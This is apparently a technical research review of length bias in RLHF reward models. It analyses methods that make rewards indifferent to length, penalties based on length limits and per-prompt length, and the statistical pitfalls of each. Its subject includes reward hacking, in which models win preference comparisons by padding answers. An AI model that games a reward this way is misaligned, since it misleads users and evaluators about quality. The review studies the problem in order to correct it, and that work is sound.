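An analyst who lets the estimated effect of length vary with the prompt has to decide how much detail to use in describing prompts. More detail makes it less likely that one estimate will combine prompts where length has different effects, but it leaves fewer comparisons for each estimate.

A rough formula shows how many comparisons an estimate needs. When the answers are closely matched, the standard error of a length slope from logistic regression is about

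2 / (s√n),

where n is the number of comparisons and s is the standard deviation of the length gap. Suppose s is 100 words. Then 10,000 comparisons give a slope per 100 words with a margin of error of about ±0.04. If the prompts are factual questions and s is only 10 words, the same number of comparisons gives a margin of ±0.4. Getting back to ±0.04 would take a million comparisons. The prompts for which extra length is most likely to be unwelcome may therefore also be the ones that need the most data.

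#### Categories

The simplest description of a prompt is its category, such as coding or translation. The results are easy to interpret, and an analyst can count how many comparisons each category has at each length gap before fitting a model. But small categories collect votes slowly. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and that an SQL ranking would need around a million votes across all prompts, because prompts about the database language SQL make up 0.6% of Chatbot Arena. By the same arithmetic, a category the size of Arena's Expert prompts would need roughly 55,000 to 90,000 votes across all prompts. These figures are for ranking many models, and estimating a single length slope could need more or fewer comparisons, depending on s.

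Prompts can also be put in the wrong category. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts from its coding category that looked like code but weren't about coding, such as text in Markdown. Even a correct category may not be useful for studying length. "Explain photosynthesis in one sentence" and "Explain photosynthesis in detail" are both requests for an explanation, but they call for answers of different lengths. Sorting prompts by whether they state a length limit would separate these better than sorting by subject, but it requires a dataset with enough stated limits. AlpacaEval has only three among its original 805 instructions, too few to measure how a limit changes the effect of length.

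#### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An analyst can let the effect of length change gradually with the embedding, so that estimates for rare prompts also draw on data from similar ones. Frick and colleagues built a system that likewise shares information across prompts. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics prompts, combining the system's predictions for 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking nearly as accurate as a separate regression on that category's training votes. The system had already learned from up to 1.5 million votes, so this approach reduces the data needed for each new ranking but not the data needed to build the system.

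An embedding may also miss differences between prompts that affect how length should be judged. Two prompts that differ only in asking for 50 words or 500 may have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject, and the regression would then give them almost the same length effect. Lack of overlap is also harder to notice, because the regression produces a smooth estimate for every prompt, including those unlike any in the data. Counting comparisons among a prompt's nearest neighbours would help, but there is no natural rule for how near a neighbour has to be.

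#### The exact prompt

Conditioning on the exact prompt removes the need to choose which prompt features matter. Comparing two answers to the same prompt already does this for estimating one effect across the whole dataset. Estimating a separate effect for each prompt takes much more data. Most prompts that users write appear in only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate a slope. Even with 100 comparisons of answers to the same prompt and a standard deviation of 100 words, the margin of error would be about ±0.4 per 100 words.

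A fixed benchmark has more data per prompt. AlpacaEval has answers from over 120 models to each instruction, which is enough to estimate a rough length slope for each one. But the longer answers may come from better models. Sampling all the answers from one model would avoid this, but their lengths would vary less. If the standard deviation were 50 words instead of 100, the analyst would need four times as many comparisons for the same precision.

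## Why can it be wrong to make the reward indifferent to length on every prompt?

Estimating how the effect of length varies between prompts takes a lot of data. A developer could avoid this by deciding in advance that length should not affect the reward for any prompt, and training the reward model accordingly. Several methods aim for this global invariance, and they have made language models less wordy. But some of them rely on statistical tests that a reward ignoring length can fail and a reward favouring length can pass. Even if the training works perfectly, a reward that ignores length is wrong when the prompt calls for a particular length.

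### The case for indifference

A language model can always add words, whether or not it knows more about the question, so length is one of the easiest ways to raise a score. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that if the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons, a reward model that only counts tokens will be right 80% of the time. In the paper's 700,000 training comparisons, the longer answer won about 60% of the time.

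*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* argues that raters favour long answers more than they should and that reward models exploit this. It compares an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones. The simplest correction, a length penalty, subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. ODIN (2024) trains one output to track length and another to track quality, then discards the length output. The paper's own method fits a curve that predicts the reward from length alone, and trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

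| Reward model | All comparisons | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When people had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model did worse than guessing. All three corrections narrowed the accuracy gap between these comparisons and those where people had preferred the longer answer, and none lowered overall accuracy. On a second base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the fitted curve cut the gap from 24 points to 8 and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

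The simple corrections also helped somewhat when the reward models chose the best of eight answers. With Qwen, ODIN reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 148 tokens to 115, and their win rate against a fixed reference rose from 73.8% to 75.6%. The length penalty had a smaller effect in the same direction. With Gemma, both corrections shortened the answers but neither raised the win rate.

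### How developers train for indifference

#### Swapping answers between prompts

Liu and colleagues divide the influences on a preference label into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and the two answers, and artifacts, which depend only on the two answers. They count length, formatting and stock phrases as artifacts, and want the reward model to predict labels from the contextual signal only. Ordinary comparisons may not be enough to train such a model. If the better answer is always longer in exact proportion to how much better it is, a reward for quality and a reward for length predict the same labels.

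To solve this, they add comparisons that contain answers to other prompts. Suppose the prompt asks what causes tides. If one answer is about tides and the other is about baking bread, they label the tides answer the winner, even if the bread answer is longer or has more bold text. If both answers come from other prompts, they label the comparison a tie. This assumes that even the losing answer to a prompt is better than an answer to some other prompt, which is usually true.

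Each original comparison could produce 14 new ones, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new comparisons and kept those that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly, leaving 2.4 million comparisons including the originals. They then tested the new reward model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | With swapped answers |
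|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Average accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but accuracy fell by four points on reasoning and slightly on ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. That would explain why the method didn't improve accuracy on reasoning, but not why it reduced it.

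They also used each reward model to label comparisons for training a language model. With the new reward model, the average answer on AlpacaEval fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the uncorrected win rate rose from 41.1% to 43.3%. We would expect this if much of the lost text was padding.

Length fits the definition of an artifact less well than a stock phrase does. An answer's word count depends only on the answer, but whether that count is right also depends on the prompt. By Liu and colleagues' definition, a preference for the longer answer is therefore an artifact, while a preference for the answer closer to the requested length is part of the contextual signal. Their method doesn't have to remove the preference for the requested length, but it can't teach it either, because a reward model can predict every new label from the topics of the answers.

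#### Penalising differences between length bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They sort answers into bins by length and compare the rewards in every pair of bins. The penalty is a sum of maximum mean discrepancies, which measure how far apart two distributions are and are zero when the distributions match:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′).

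A larger λ gives the penalty more weight. The bins pool answers from all prompts, so a one-line answer about a capital city and a long travel itinerary fall into different bins. The penalty is lower if their rewards are similar.

Wang and colleagues' "conditional" version of the penalty makes the same comparison between bins, but separately for chosen and rejected answers. It doesn't condition on the prompt, so it still compares the chosen one-line answer with the chosen itinerary.

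Language models trained with either version beat the starting model more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty.

#### Rewriting answers at another length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the length of individual answers instead of penalising a statistical association. They took comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition, while others changed the content but kept the length, for example by leaving out details. A trained classifier then removed rewrites that had not kept or changed the meaning as intended.

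Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. To test for length bias, Kim and colleagues rewrite A at B's length and call the result A′. If the reward model prefers B to A′, A seems to have won because of its length, since A′ says the same thing as A. They count a comparison as biased if more than half of such rewrites reverse the preference. By this measure, 47% of 49,861 comparisons were biased.

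They then trained reward models to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to a worse answer of the same length. Their stated aim was a reward that changes with content but barely with length. After one language model was trained on such a reward, the average length of its answers fell from 2,048 to 1,118, and its uncorrected win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%.

The reward model itself was less impressive. On Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The original model did so badly because it favoured length. The corrected model no longer made that systematic mistake, but it did no better than chance. Its average on the first version of RewardBench was 50.6%, up from 48.6%. The training removed most of the preference for length, but these results provide little evidence that the model learned to judge content well instead.

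### A reward can ignore length and still correlate with it

The prompt affects both the length of an answer and how good it is likely to be, so a reward can depend on length statistically without using it. This means that dependence on length is not always a sign of bias. It also contradicts Wang and colleagues' justification for their penalty, which is that a reward that is counterfactually invariant to length must also be statistically independent of it.

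Suppose factual questions get 20-word answers that are correct 90% of the time, and legal questions get 400-word answers that are correct 50% of the time. A reward model gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Padding or trimming an answer never changes its reward, so the reward is invariant to length. But the average reward is 0.9 among short answers and 0.5 among long ones, so the penalty is above zero.

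The reward model could equalise the averages by adding 0.4 to the reward for every answer to a legal question. This wouldn't change the predicted labels, because the shift depends only on the prompt. But the rewards would then be 0 or 1 for factual questions and 0.4 or 1.4 for legal ones, in different proportions. Wang and colleagues' penalty compares whole distributions, so it would still be above zero. Training could lower the penalty by changing the gap between the rewards for correct and incorrect legal answers, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

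Comparing answers to the same prompt would remove this problem, but independence from length would still be the wrong test if length and content were related among those answers. In Su and colleagues' mathematics experiments, shorter answers to the same question tended to be correct more often, so a reward based only on correctness would fall as length increased. When a user requests a detailed explanation, longer answers may cover more of what the user asked for, and a reward based only on coverage would then rise with length.

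#### The assumption that fails

A theorem by Veitch and colleagues derives independence from invariance, but the result depends on how the data arose. In one case, which resembles preference data, the text causes the label, as when a person reads a review and decides whether it is helpful, and the attribute and the label may share a common cause. If neither the attribute nor the label affected which records entered the dataset, an invariant prediction must be independent of the attribute.

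However, the theorem also assumes that the part of the text the attribute doesn't affect is statistically independent of the attribute. Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to the prompt and answer as a single text. The answer's length can't affect the prompt, which was written first, so the prompt belongs to the unaffected part. But the prompt strongly affects the answer's length, so the assumption fails for nearly any dataset with varied prompts.

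Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the unaffected part of the text and the attribute may have a common cause, in which case their procedure is "overly conservative" and discards more information than necessary. In the example above, it could discard the information that distinguishes correct from incorrect legal answers.

They also warn against a penalty that doesn't match the causal structure. In one experiment, they trained models to predict from a review whether a product was clothing, then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones to see if the predictions changed. The product affects what the reviewer writes, so the theorem requires independence within each category. When they required independence across all reviews instead, the models became more sensitive to the swapped adjectives.

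#### An artifact that no prompt asks for

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows clearly that causal structure matters. Each prompt contained a question, the correct answer and a statement that the user was unsure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability, and otherwise to the rejected one. They then trained language models and sampled fifty answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all fifty answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

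The theorem helps explain the difference. An ideal reward would ignore the phrase and give 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected one. Since 80% of the answers with the phrase are chosen, the average reward would be 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The unconditional penalty would therefore penalize the ideal reward. The conditional penalty wouldn't, because chosen answers all get 1 and rejected answers all get 0, with or without the phrase.

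In this experiment, the label determined where the phrase went, so comparing answers with the same label removed the misleading association. Much of the association between length and reward comes through the prompt instead, and splitting answers by label doesn't remove that part. Users also often care about length, whereas none would miss the phrase. Success with an artifact like this is therefore weak evidence about length.

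### A reward can pass the test and keep its bias

Veitch and colleagues also point out that, under their assumptions, independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A reward can easily meet the independence requirement and still be biased by length.

Measure length in hundreds of words, and let an answer's length be L = M + N. Here M is the average length for the prompt, and N is the amount by which this answer differs from that average. Suppose M and N are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Now consider the reward

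r = 0.5L − 0.667M.

Its covariance with length is

Cov(r, L) = 0.5 × (3 + 1) − 0.667 × 3 = 0.

Because r and L are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so the reward has the same distribution at every length and the penalty is zero.

But M is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the reward model compares two of them. If one answer is 200 words longer, its reward is higher by 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives it a 73% chance of winning. The reward 0.5L, which has the full length bias, gives the same 73%. The two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, so ideal training would produce the same language model from either.

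A reward model could learn this kind of shift because its input includes the prompt, which often roughly predicts how long the answers will be. If longer answers tend to win in the training data, a reward model that keeps its length bias and adds the shift will fit the labels better than one without the bias, even though both can have a penalty of zero. Splitting the answers into chosen and rejected groups doesn't prevent this, since a similar shift works in both.

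The correlation penalty in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* has the same gap, because the training batches contain answers to different prompts. The paper shows that its corrected rewards are almost flat when plotted against length, but a reward with a large slope on every prompt could look just as flat. The paper also shows that the corrected reward model chose shorter answers when selecting from eight answers to the same prompt. This evidence is more convincing, because shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount would not change which answer is chosen.

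Swapping answers between prompts can leave a reward model that still favors longer on-topic answers. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to any off-topic answer and 5 + 0.5L to any on-topic answer. An answer to the right prompt then beats an answer to another prompt at least 99% of the time, and two off-topic answers tie, as Liu and colleagues' new labels require. But an on-topic answer that is 200 words longer than another still has a 73% chance of winning. The new comparisons provide no evidence against this reward, because none of them contains two on-topic answers of different lengths.

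#### Does this happen in practice?

The loophole exists in theory, but reward models may not learn to use it in training. Wang and colleagues sampled fifty answers to each prompt and ranked them by reward. As they increased the weight on the penalty, shorter answers moved up the rankings. A shift that depends only on the prompt can't reorder answers to that prompt, so the penalty must have changed how the reward model treated length within prompts. Liu and colleagues' language models also wrote shorter answers, which the reward of 5 + 0.5L would not have caused.

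Neither result shows that the bias was gone. A reward model that ranks shorter answers higher than before may have lost its preference for length, kept some of it, or acquired a preference for brevity. To tell these apart, a developer would need to measure how reward varies with length on each prompt, and ideally how the reward responds when only the length changes.

Fein and colleagues make a related criticism of corrections that model the overall relation between length and reward. Such corrections can succeed on statistics pooled over prompts and still fail when a reward model chooses among answers to one prompt. They compared one such correction with their own method, which finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates verbose answers from concise ones. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and correlated length with reward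 within each set. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 with their method, and the pooled correction did less well. The original correlations were already small, so these results are better evidence about which measure to use than about how much bias remained.

### The best length differs between prompts

The problems with correlation don't apply to Kim and colleagues' method, which changes an answer's length directly. But even if the method worked perfectly and produced a reward that depends only on content, that reward would still be wrong on some prompts.

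Suppose one prompt is best answered in 50 words and another in 400, and the loss on each is the square of log₂(actual length / best length), so an answer half or twice the best length has a loss of 1. If a language model writes answers of the same length to both prompts, its average loss is lowest at √(50 × 400), or about 141 words. That is about 2.8 times too long for the first prompt and 2.8 times too short for the second, so the loss is 1.5² = 2.25 on each. If the model instead writes 50 words for the first and 400 for the second, the loss is zero.

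With an invariant reward, a language model keeps its original length habits among answers with the same content, so it isn't forced to write 141 words every time. The formula for the trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If two answers have the same content but different lengths, an invariant reward multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change.

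How much this matters depends on the starting model. If it already writes 50 words for the first prompt and 400 for the second, an invariant reward does no harm and avoids the lengthening that a biased reward would cause. If it writes 141 words for both, the loss stays at 2.25. If it writes four times too much for both, the loss is 4 on each prompt, and an invariant reward does not train it to write less. The last case is realistic, since *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* found that several models wrote three to ten times as much as the reference answers.

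#### When the prompt states a length

Kim and colleagues use the prompt "What is an apple? Answer in 5 words." to show how an instruction can control length. They treat the instruction as an experimental tool and want the reward to stay the same whether or not the answer is short. But a user who writes that prompt wants five words. Because Kim and colleagues define content by meaning alone, their target gives "An edible fruit from trees" the same reward as a fifty-word paragraph with the same meaning, even though only the first answer does what the user asked.

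Counting instruction-following as part of the content would preserve the principle, but only by making it depend on the prompt. The same change from five words to fifty would then alter the content on one prompt and not on another. A method that treats all rewrites with the same meaning as equal couldn't make that distinction.

The evidence on whether training for invariance makes models worse at following instructions is weak. Kim and colleagues' main reward model scored 27.5% on the precise instruction-following part of the second version of RewardBench before the extra training and 19.7% after it. Another model they trained scored 25.7%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports small improvements on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following for language models, from 17.4% to 19.0% with Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% with Gemma. All of these scores are low,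 and none separately measures how well models follow instructions about length.

The main evaluations would probably not detect the problem. Liu, Kim and their colleagues report their largest gains in length-controlled win rates, which rose from 33.5% to 52.5% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This measure compares models as if their answers were equally long, so a model that ignored every word limit could still score high.

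### Overcorrection

Trying to remove a preference for long responses can also create a preference for short ones. When Fein and colleagues padded correct mathematics solutions, several newer reward models sometimes scored the padded solutions below concise wrong ones.

The oldest reward model had the opposite bias. It chose between ordinary correct and incorrect solutions no better than chance, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was padded. It therefore appeared better at mathematics when the correct solution was longer, even though the padding added no mathematical content.

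A pooled correlation would not have revealed the newer models' bias against length. On RewardBench 2, a broader set of prompts and answers, the correlation between length and reward was 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models. A developer seeing only this figure might conclude that the model still favoured long answers and add a stronger penalty. But Fein and colleagues group it with the models that overcorrect, and their correction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31. The two tests used different prompts, so the model may treat length differently on each. Better answers in RewardBench 2 may also tend to be longer, in which case even a reward that ignored length would correlate with it.

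For the oldest model, the same correction reduced the pooled correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. The method could move the correlation in opposite directions because Fein and colleagues had calibrated it by changing the length of correct solutions, not by aiming for a correlation of zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A reward model may be right to score a concise solution higher than a padded one, since someone who asks how many apples are left may reasonably prefer it. The model has clearly overcorrected for length when brevity outweighs correctness. A uniform length penalty makes this more likely as answers get longer. If being correct is worth 1 point and every 100 words subtracts 0.4 points, a correct answer that is 300 words longer than an incorrect one scores 0.2 points lower.

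#### A narrower target

Fein and colleagues ask only that length not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. The reward can still rise with length when longer answers are correct more often, and fall when they are correct less often. Developers can measure whether a reward meets this condition, at least in mathematics and other subjects with known answers.

In best-of-64 selection on held-out mathematics problems, their correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward on each question from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so removing the remaining length bias did little to help these reward models find correct solutions, though it did no harm.

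The narrower target is harder to apply to open-ended requests. Fein and colleagues note that the trade-off between length and correctness is difficult to measure when nobody can verify the answer. A good essay or useful advice also requires more than correctness. Two sentences of advice may contain no errors and still leave out most of what the user needed.

Even with known answers, requiring equal rewards for equally correct responses is too strict when the prompt asks for a certain length. If a user wants a proof in under 100 words, a correct proof of 80 words should score higher than a correct proof of 400. Fein and colleagues' test avoids this conflict because it uses ordinary school problems and doesn't vary the requested length.

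*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* acknowledges a similar problem with its stricter target of zero correlation between reward and length. It notes that some users ask for long responses and that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones. If the true correlation between length and preference isn't zero, a reward model that meets the target overcorrects on some prompts, and we can't tell which ones from the pooled correlation.

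## How can a reward model judge length by what the prompt calls for?

In an earlier example, one prompt was best answered in 50 words and another in 400. A reward suited to both would lower the score of an answer as its length moves away from the appropriate length. Let L be the length of the answer, L*(x) the appropriate length for prompt x, and q(x, y) everything else that makes the answer good. One such reward is

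r(x, y) = q(x, y) − k[log₂(L / L*(x))]²,

where k sets how much a poor fit costs. Suppose k is 0.25 and two otherwise equal answers have 100 and 400 words. On the first prompt they lose 0.25 and 2.25 points, so the shorter one has an 88% chance of winning. On the second they lose 1 and 0, and the longer one has a 73% chance.

Preference datasets don't record L*(x), and none of the methods below estimates it directly. They use substitutes, such as a word limit written into the prompt, the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, or a guess at the style the user wants.

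### Stating the length in the prompt

A word limit in the prompt helps a reward model judge length, but a model also has to learn to use it. In the 2024 tests reported in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, GPT-4 Turbo broke almost half of the limits. The paper notes that public preference datasets contain few prompts with length instructions. It proposes length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which adds limits to existing prompts and assigns new labels by rule, so no further human judgements are needed.

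Suppose someone asks how noise-cancelling headphones work, and raters prefer a 150-word answer to a 60-word one. LIFT keeps this comparison and adds two more:

| Prompt | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 150 words | 60 words |
| The question, with a limit of 160 words | 150 words | 60 words |
| The question, with a limit of 100 words | 60 words | 150 words |

The looser limit is ten words above the length of the longer answer, so both answers satisfy it and the raters' choice stands. The tighter limit is a random number between the two lengths, so the 150-word answer exceeds it and loses. If raters had preferred the 60-word answer, that answer would win all three comparisons. The procedure skips pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than ten words.

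The reversed label raises the loss of a reward that ignores the limit. A reward that depends only on the answer, apart from a shift for each prompt, must predict the same probability in all three rows. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.64, which it reaches by giving the 150-word answer a 67% chance of being preferred. A reward that compares the answer's length with the limit can bring the loss close to zero. Swapping answers between prompts, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't penalize a reward for ignoring the limit.

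The researchers started with 3,200 human comparisons, dropped 223 and made two new ones from each of the rest, for a total of 5,954. Raters preferred the longer answer in 1,894 of the original pairs, so the rule should reverse that many labels. The paper gives 1,083, but that is the number of pairs in which the shorter answer won. Under the rule, the shorter answer wins 68% of the new comparisons, so LIFT may simply teach brevity.

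#### What LIFT changed

The experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal trained model to read a reward off the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Training on the LIFT comparisons therefore changes both the reward and the answers.

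The researchers tested the models on their word-limited version of AlpacaEval, in which any answer over the limit loses. The last column below shows the win rate divided by the share of answers that stayed within the limit.

| Starting model | Training | Broke the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | DPO with a uniform length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
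| Llama 2 70B | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% |

*Results with stated word limits, from Following Length Constraints in Instructions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.*

LIFT greatly reduced violations of the length limit in the two models that had not already learned to follow instructions. Almost all of their gain in win rate came from staying within the limit, since compliant answers won about as often as before. The comparison is rough because the models complied on different prompts.

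LIFT models didn't meet the length limits just by writing shorter answers in general. When the researchers cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original size, the LIFT version of Llama 2 70B still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the version with a uniform penalty broke more and more as the limits tightened. On prompts with no limit, LIFT made two models' answers longer than ordinary DPO did and two other models' answers shorter.

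On prompts without length limits, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points for three models but fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The paper describes performance as comparable overall.

LIFT's main weakness is that it trains on stated length limits, while most prompts only imply a length. It also covers only maximum lengths, in one fixed wording, and treats them as absolute. If the limit is 100 words, an excellent answer of 101 words ranks below a poor one of 60. Some users would want that, but others mean "100 words" as a rough guide.

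#### Comparing prompts instead of answers

The Bradley–Terry formula can also hold the answer fixed and compare two prompts, an approach known as response-conditioned modelling. The 150-word answer suits a limit of 160 words better than a limit of 100, so a reward model could learn from

P(x₁ suits y better than x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)).

The content is identical on both sides, so neither correctness nor tone can explain the label. But the shift c(x) no longer cancels. If every label favours the prompt whose limit the answer satisfies, and all limits are maximums, the winning prompt always has the higher limit. A reward model could then predict every label by scoring all answers higher under looser limits, without learning which answer suits a given prompt. Adding prompts with minimum lengths or also training on LIFT's comparisons would break this pattern.

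### Measuring length against other answers to the same prompt

When a prompt states no limit, a developer can compare an answer's length with the lengths of the model's other answers to that prompt. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Many of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each one:

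A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Nohara and colleagues tested a length penalty by Arora and Zanette that gives a correct answer the reward

1 − α · σ[(L − mean(x)) / SD(x)]

and an incorrect answer zero. Here mean(x) and SD(x) are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to prompt x. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85.

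Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of each extra word depend on how much the length of correct answers varies for that prompt. Suppose correct answers to a factual question average 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5, while correct answers to a request for a proof average 400, with a standard deviation of 100. Ten extra words move the factual answer by two standard deviations but the proof by only a tenth of one.

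Subtracting the average has less effect. If the penalty is linear, the subtraction shifts the scores of all correct answers to a prompt by the same amount, so the gap between any two of them stays the same. It still affects the gap between correct and incorrect answers, because incorrect ones get no length penalty. Without the subtraction, correct answers would lose more of their lead over incorrect ones on prompts that need long answers.

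#### Making the penalty depend on difficulty

Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, use a linear version that grows with the number of correct answers, n, in a group of eight. A correct answer loses

α(1 − e^(−αn)) · (L − mean(x)) / SD(x).

With their α of 0.2, an answer one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.16 if all eight answers are correct, but only 0.07 if two are. The penalty therefore pushes the model harder to be brief on easy questions.

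When all eight answers are correct, only length varies the reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these differences to a standard deviation of one, however small α is. Correct answers that are longer than average then get negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues raise any such advantage to the smallest positive one in the group.

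Tan and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Average length fell from 7,263 tokens to 4,656. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.5% and from 93.4% to 94.4% on two easier sets of problems. It fell from 55.0% to 52.7% and from 42.0% to 39.2% on two hard competitions. They suggest that the method may cut reasoning steps that hard problems need. The penalty may not account for the whole reduction in length, because the method also gives less weight to reasoning that follows the first correct answer.

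Both penalties always favour the shorter of two correct answers, and the prompt changes only how heavily each extra word is penalised. The average is also not a reliable guide to the appropriate length. If a model habitually writes answers that are four times too long, its average is four times too high. The average then falls as training shortens the answers, and the formula doesn't indicate when to stop shortening them. Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between models and methods.

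#### Setting the sign question by question

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the answers to each question to decide whether to reward or penalise length. They first sampled 64 answers per question from three sizes of Qwen3. On questions that a model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers. On easier and harder questions, accuracy changed little with length.

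Their method, CARE, samples 16 answers to a question during training, sorts them by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward is

r = y + d · L / L_max,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The sign d is −1 if the shorter half is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. L_max is 6,144 tokens, the longest answer allowed in training.

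Suppose six of the shorter answers and three of the longer ones are correct. Because the shorter half is more accurate, d is −1, and correct answers of 1,536 and 3,072 tokens get 0.75 and 0.5. If the longer half had been more accurate, d would be +1 and the same answers would get 1.25 and 1.5. An incorrect answer never scores above a correct one, but when d is +1, a long incorrect answer scores above a short incorrect one.

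The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems. The accuracy-scaled penalty is larger per token on questions the model usually gets right.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Accuracy-scaled penalty | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 42.3%, 9,862 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 54.9%, 7,389 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
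| Qwen3-8B | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 58.8%, 8,292 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

*From He and colleagues.*

CARE had the best averages for all three models, though its lead over the alternatives was small for the largest.

The sign is noisy. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and length makes no difference. Two groups of eight answers will have equal numbers correct only 20% of the time, so CARE will reward or penalise length by chance the other 80%. He and colleagues recalculated the sign from only four of the 16 answers. It matched the full group's sign on 87–91% of questions, depending on the model, but on only about 51% of those where the full group's sign wasn't zero. The full group's sign must therefore have been zero on at least 73–81% of questions, so the high overall agreement comes mostly from questions where CARE neither rewards nor penalises length.

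When He and colleagues weighted the length term by the size of the difference in accuracy, average accuracy was lower and answers were longer for all three models, even though smaller rewards for small differences might be expected to reduce this noise. Signs that arise by chance may do little harm if they cancel out over many questions.

Even a reliable sign would measure only an association, because false starts can make the longer answers to a question less accurate. Accuracy rose after training, so the signal seems useful anyway, perhaps because rewarding brevity discourages false starts.

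#### When only preferences are available

These methods depend on a reliable measure of correctness, and requests for advice or an essay have none. A developer could use a reward model's score instead, but a length bias in that score would then determine the sign of d. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 words, and the longer half of the answers averages 200 words more than the shorter half. If both halves are equally good, the longer half still scores 0.4 points higher. CARE would then set d to +1 and reward length a second time.

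Human labels avoid this circularity, but each prompt has too few of them to show reliably whether raters prefer the longer answer. If raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time on a prompt, a single label will favor the shorter one 40% of the time. It takes about 65 labels for the majority to favor the longer answer 95% of the time. A developer would have to pool labels from similar prompts, which requires each type of prompt to have responses of different lengths.

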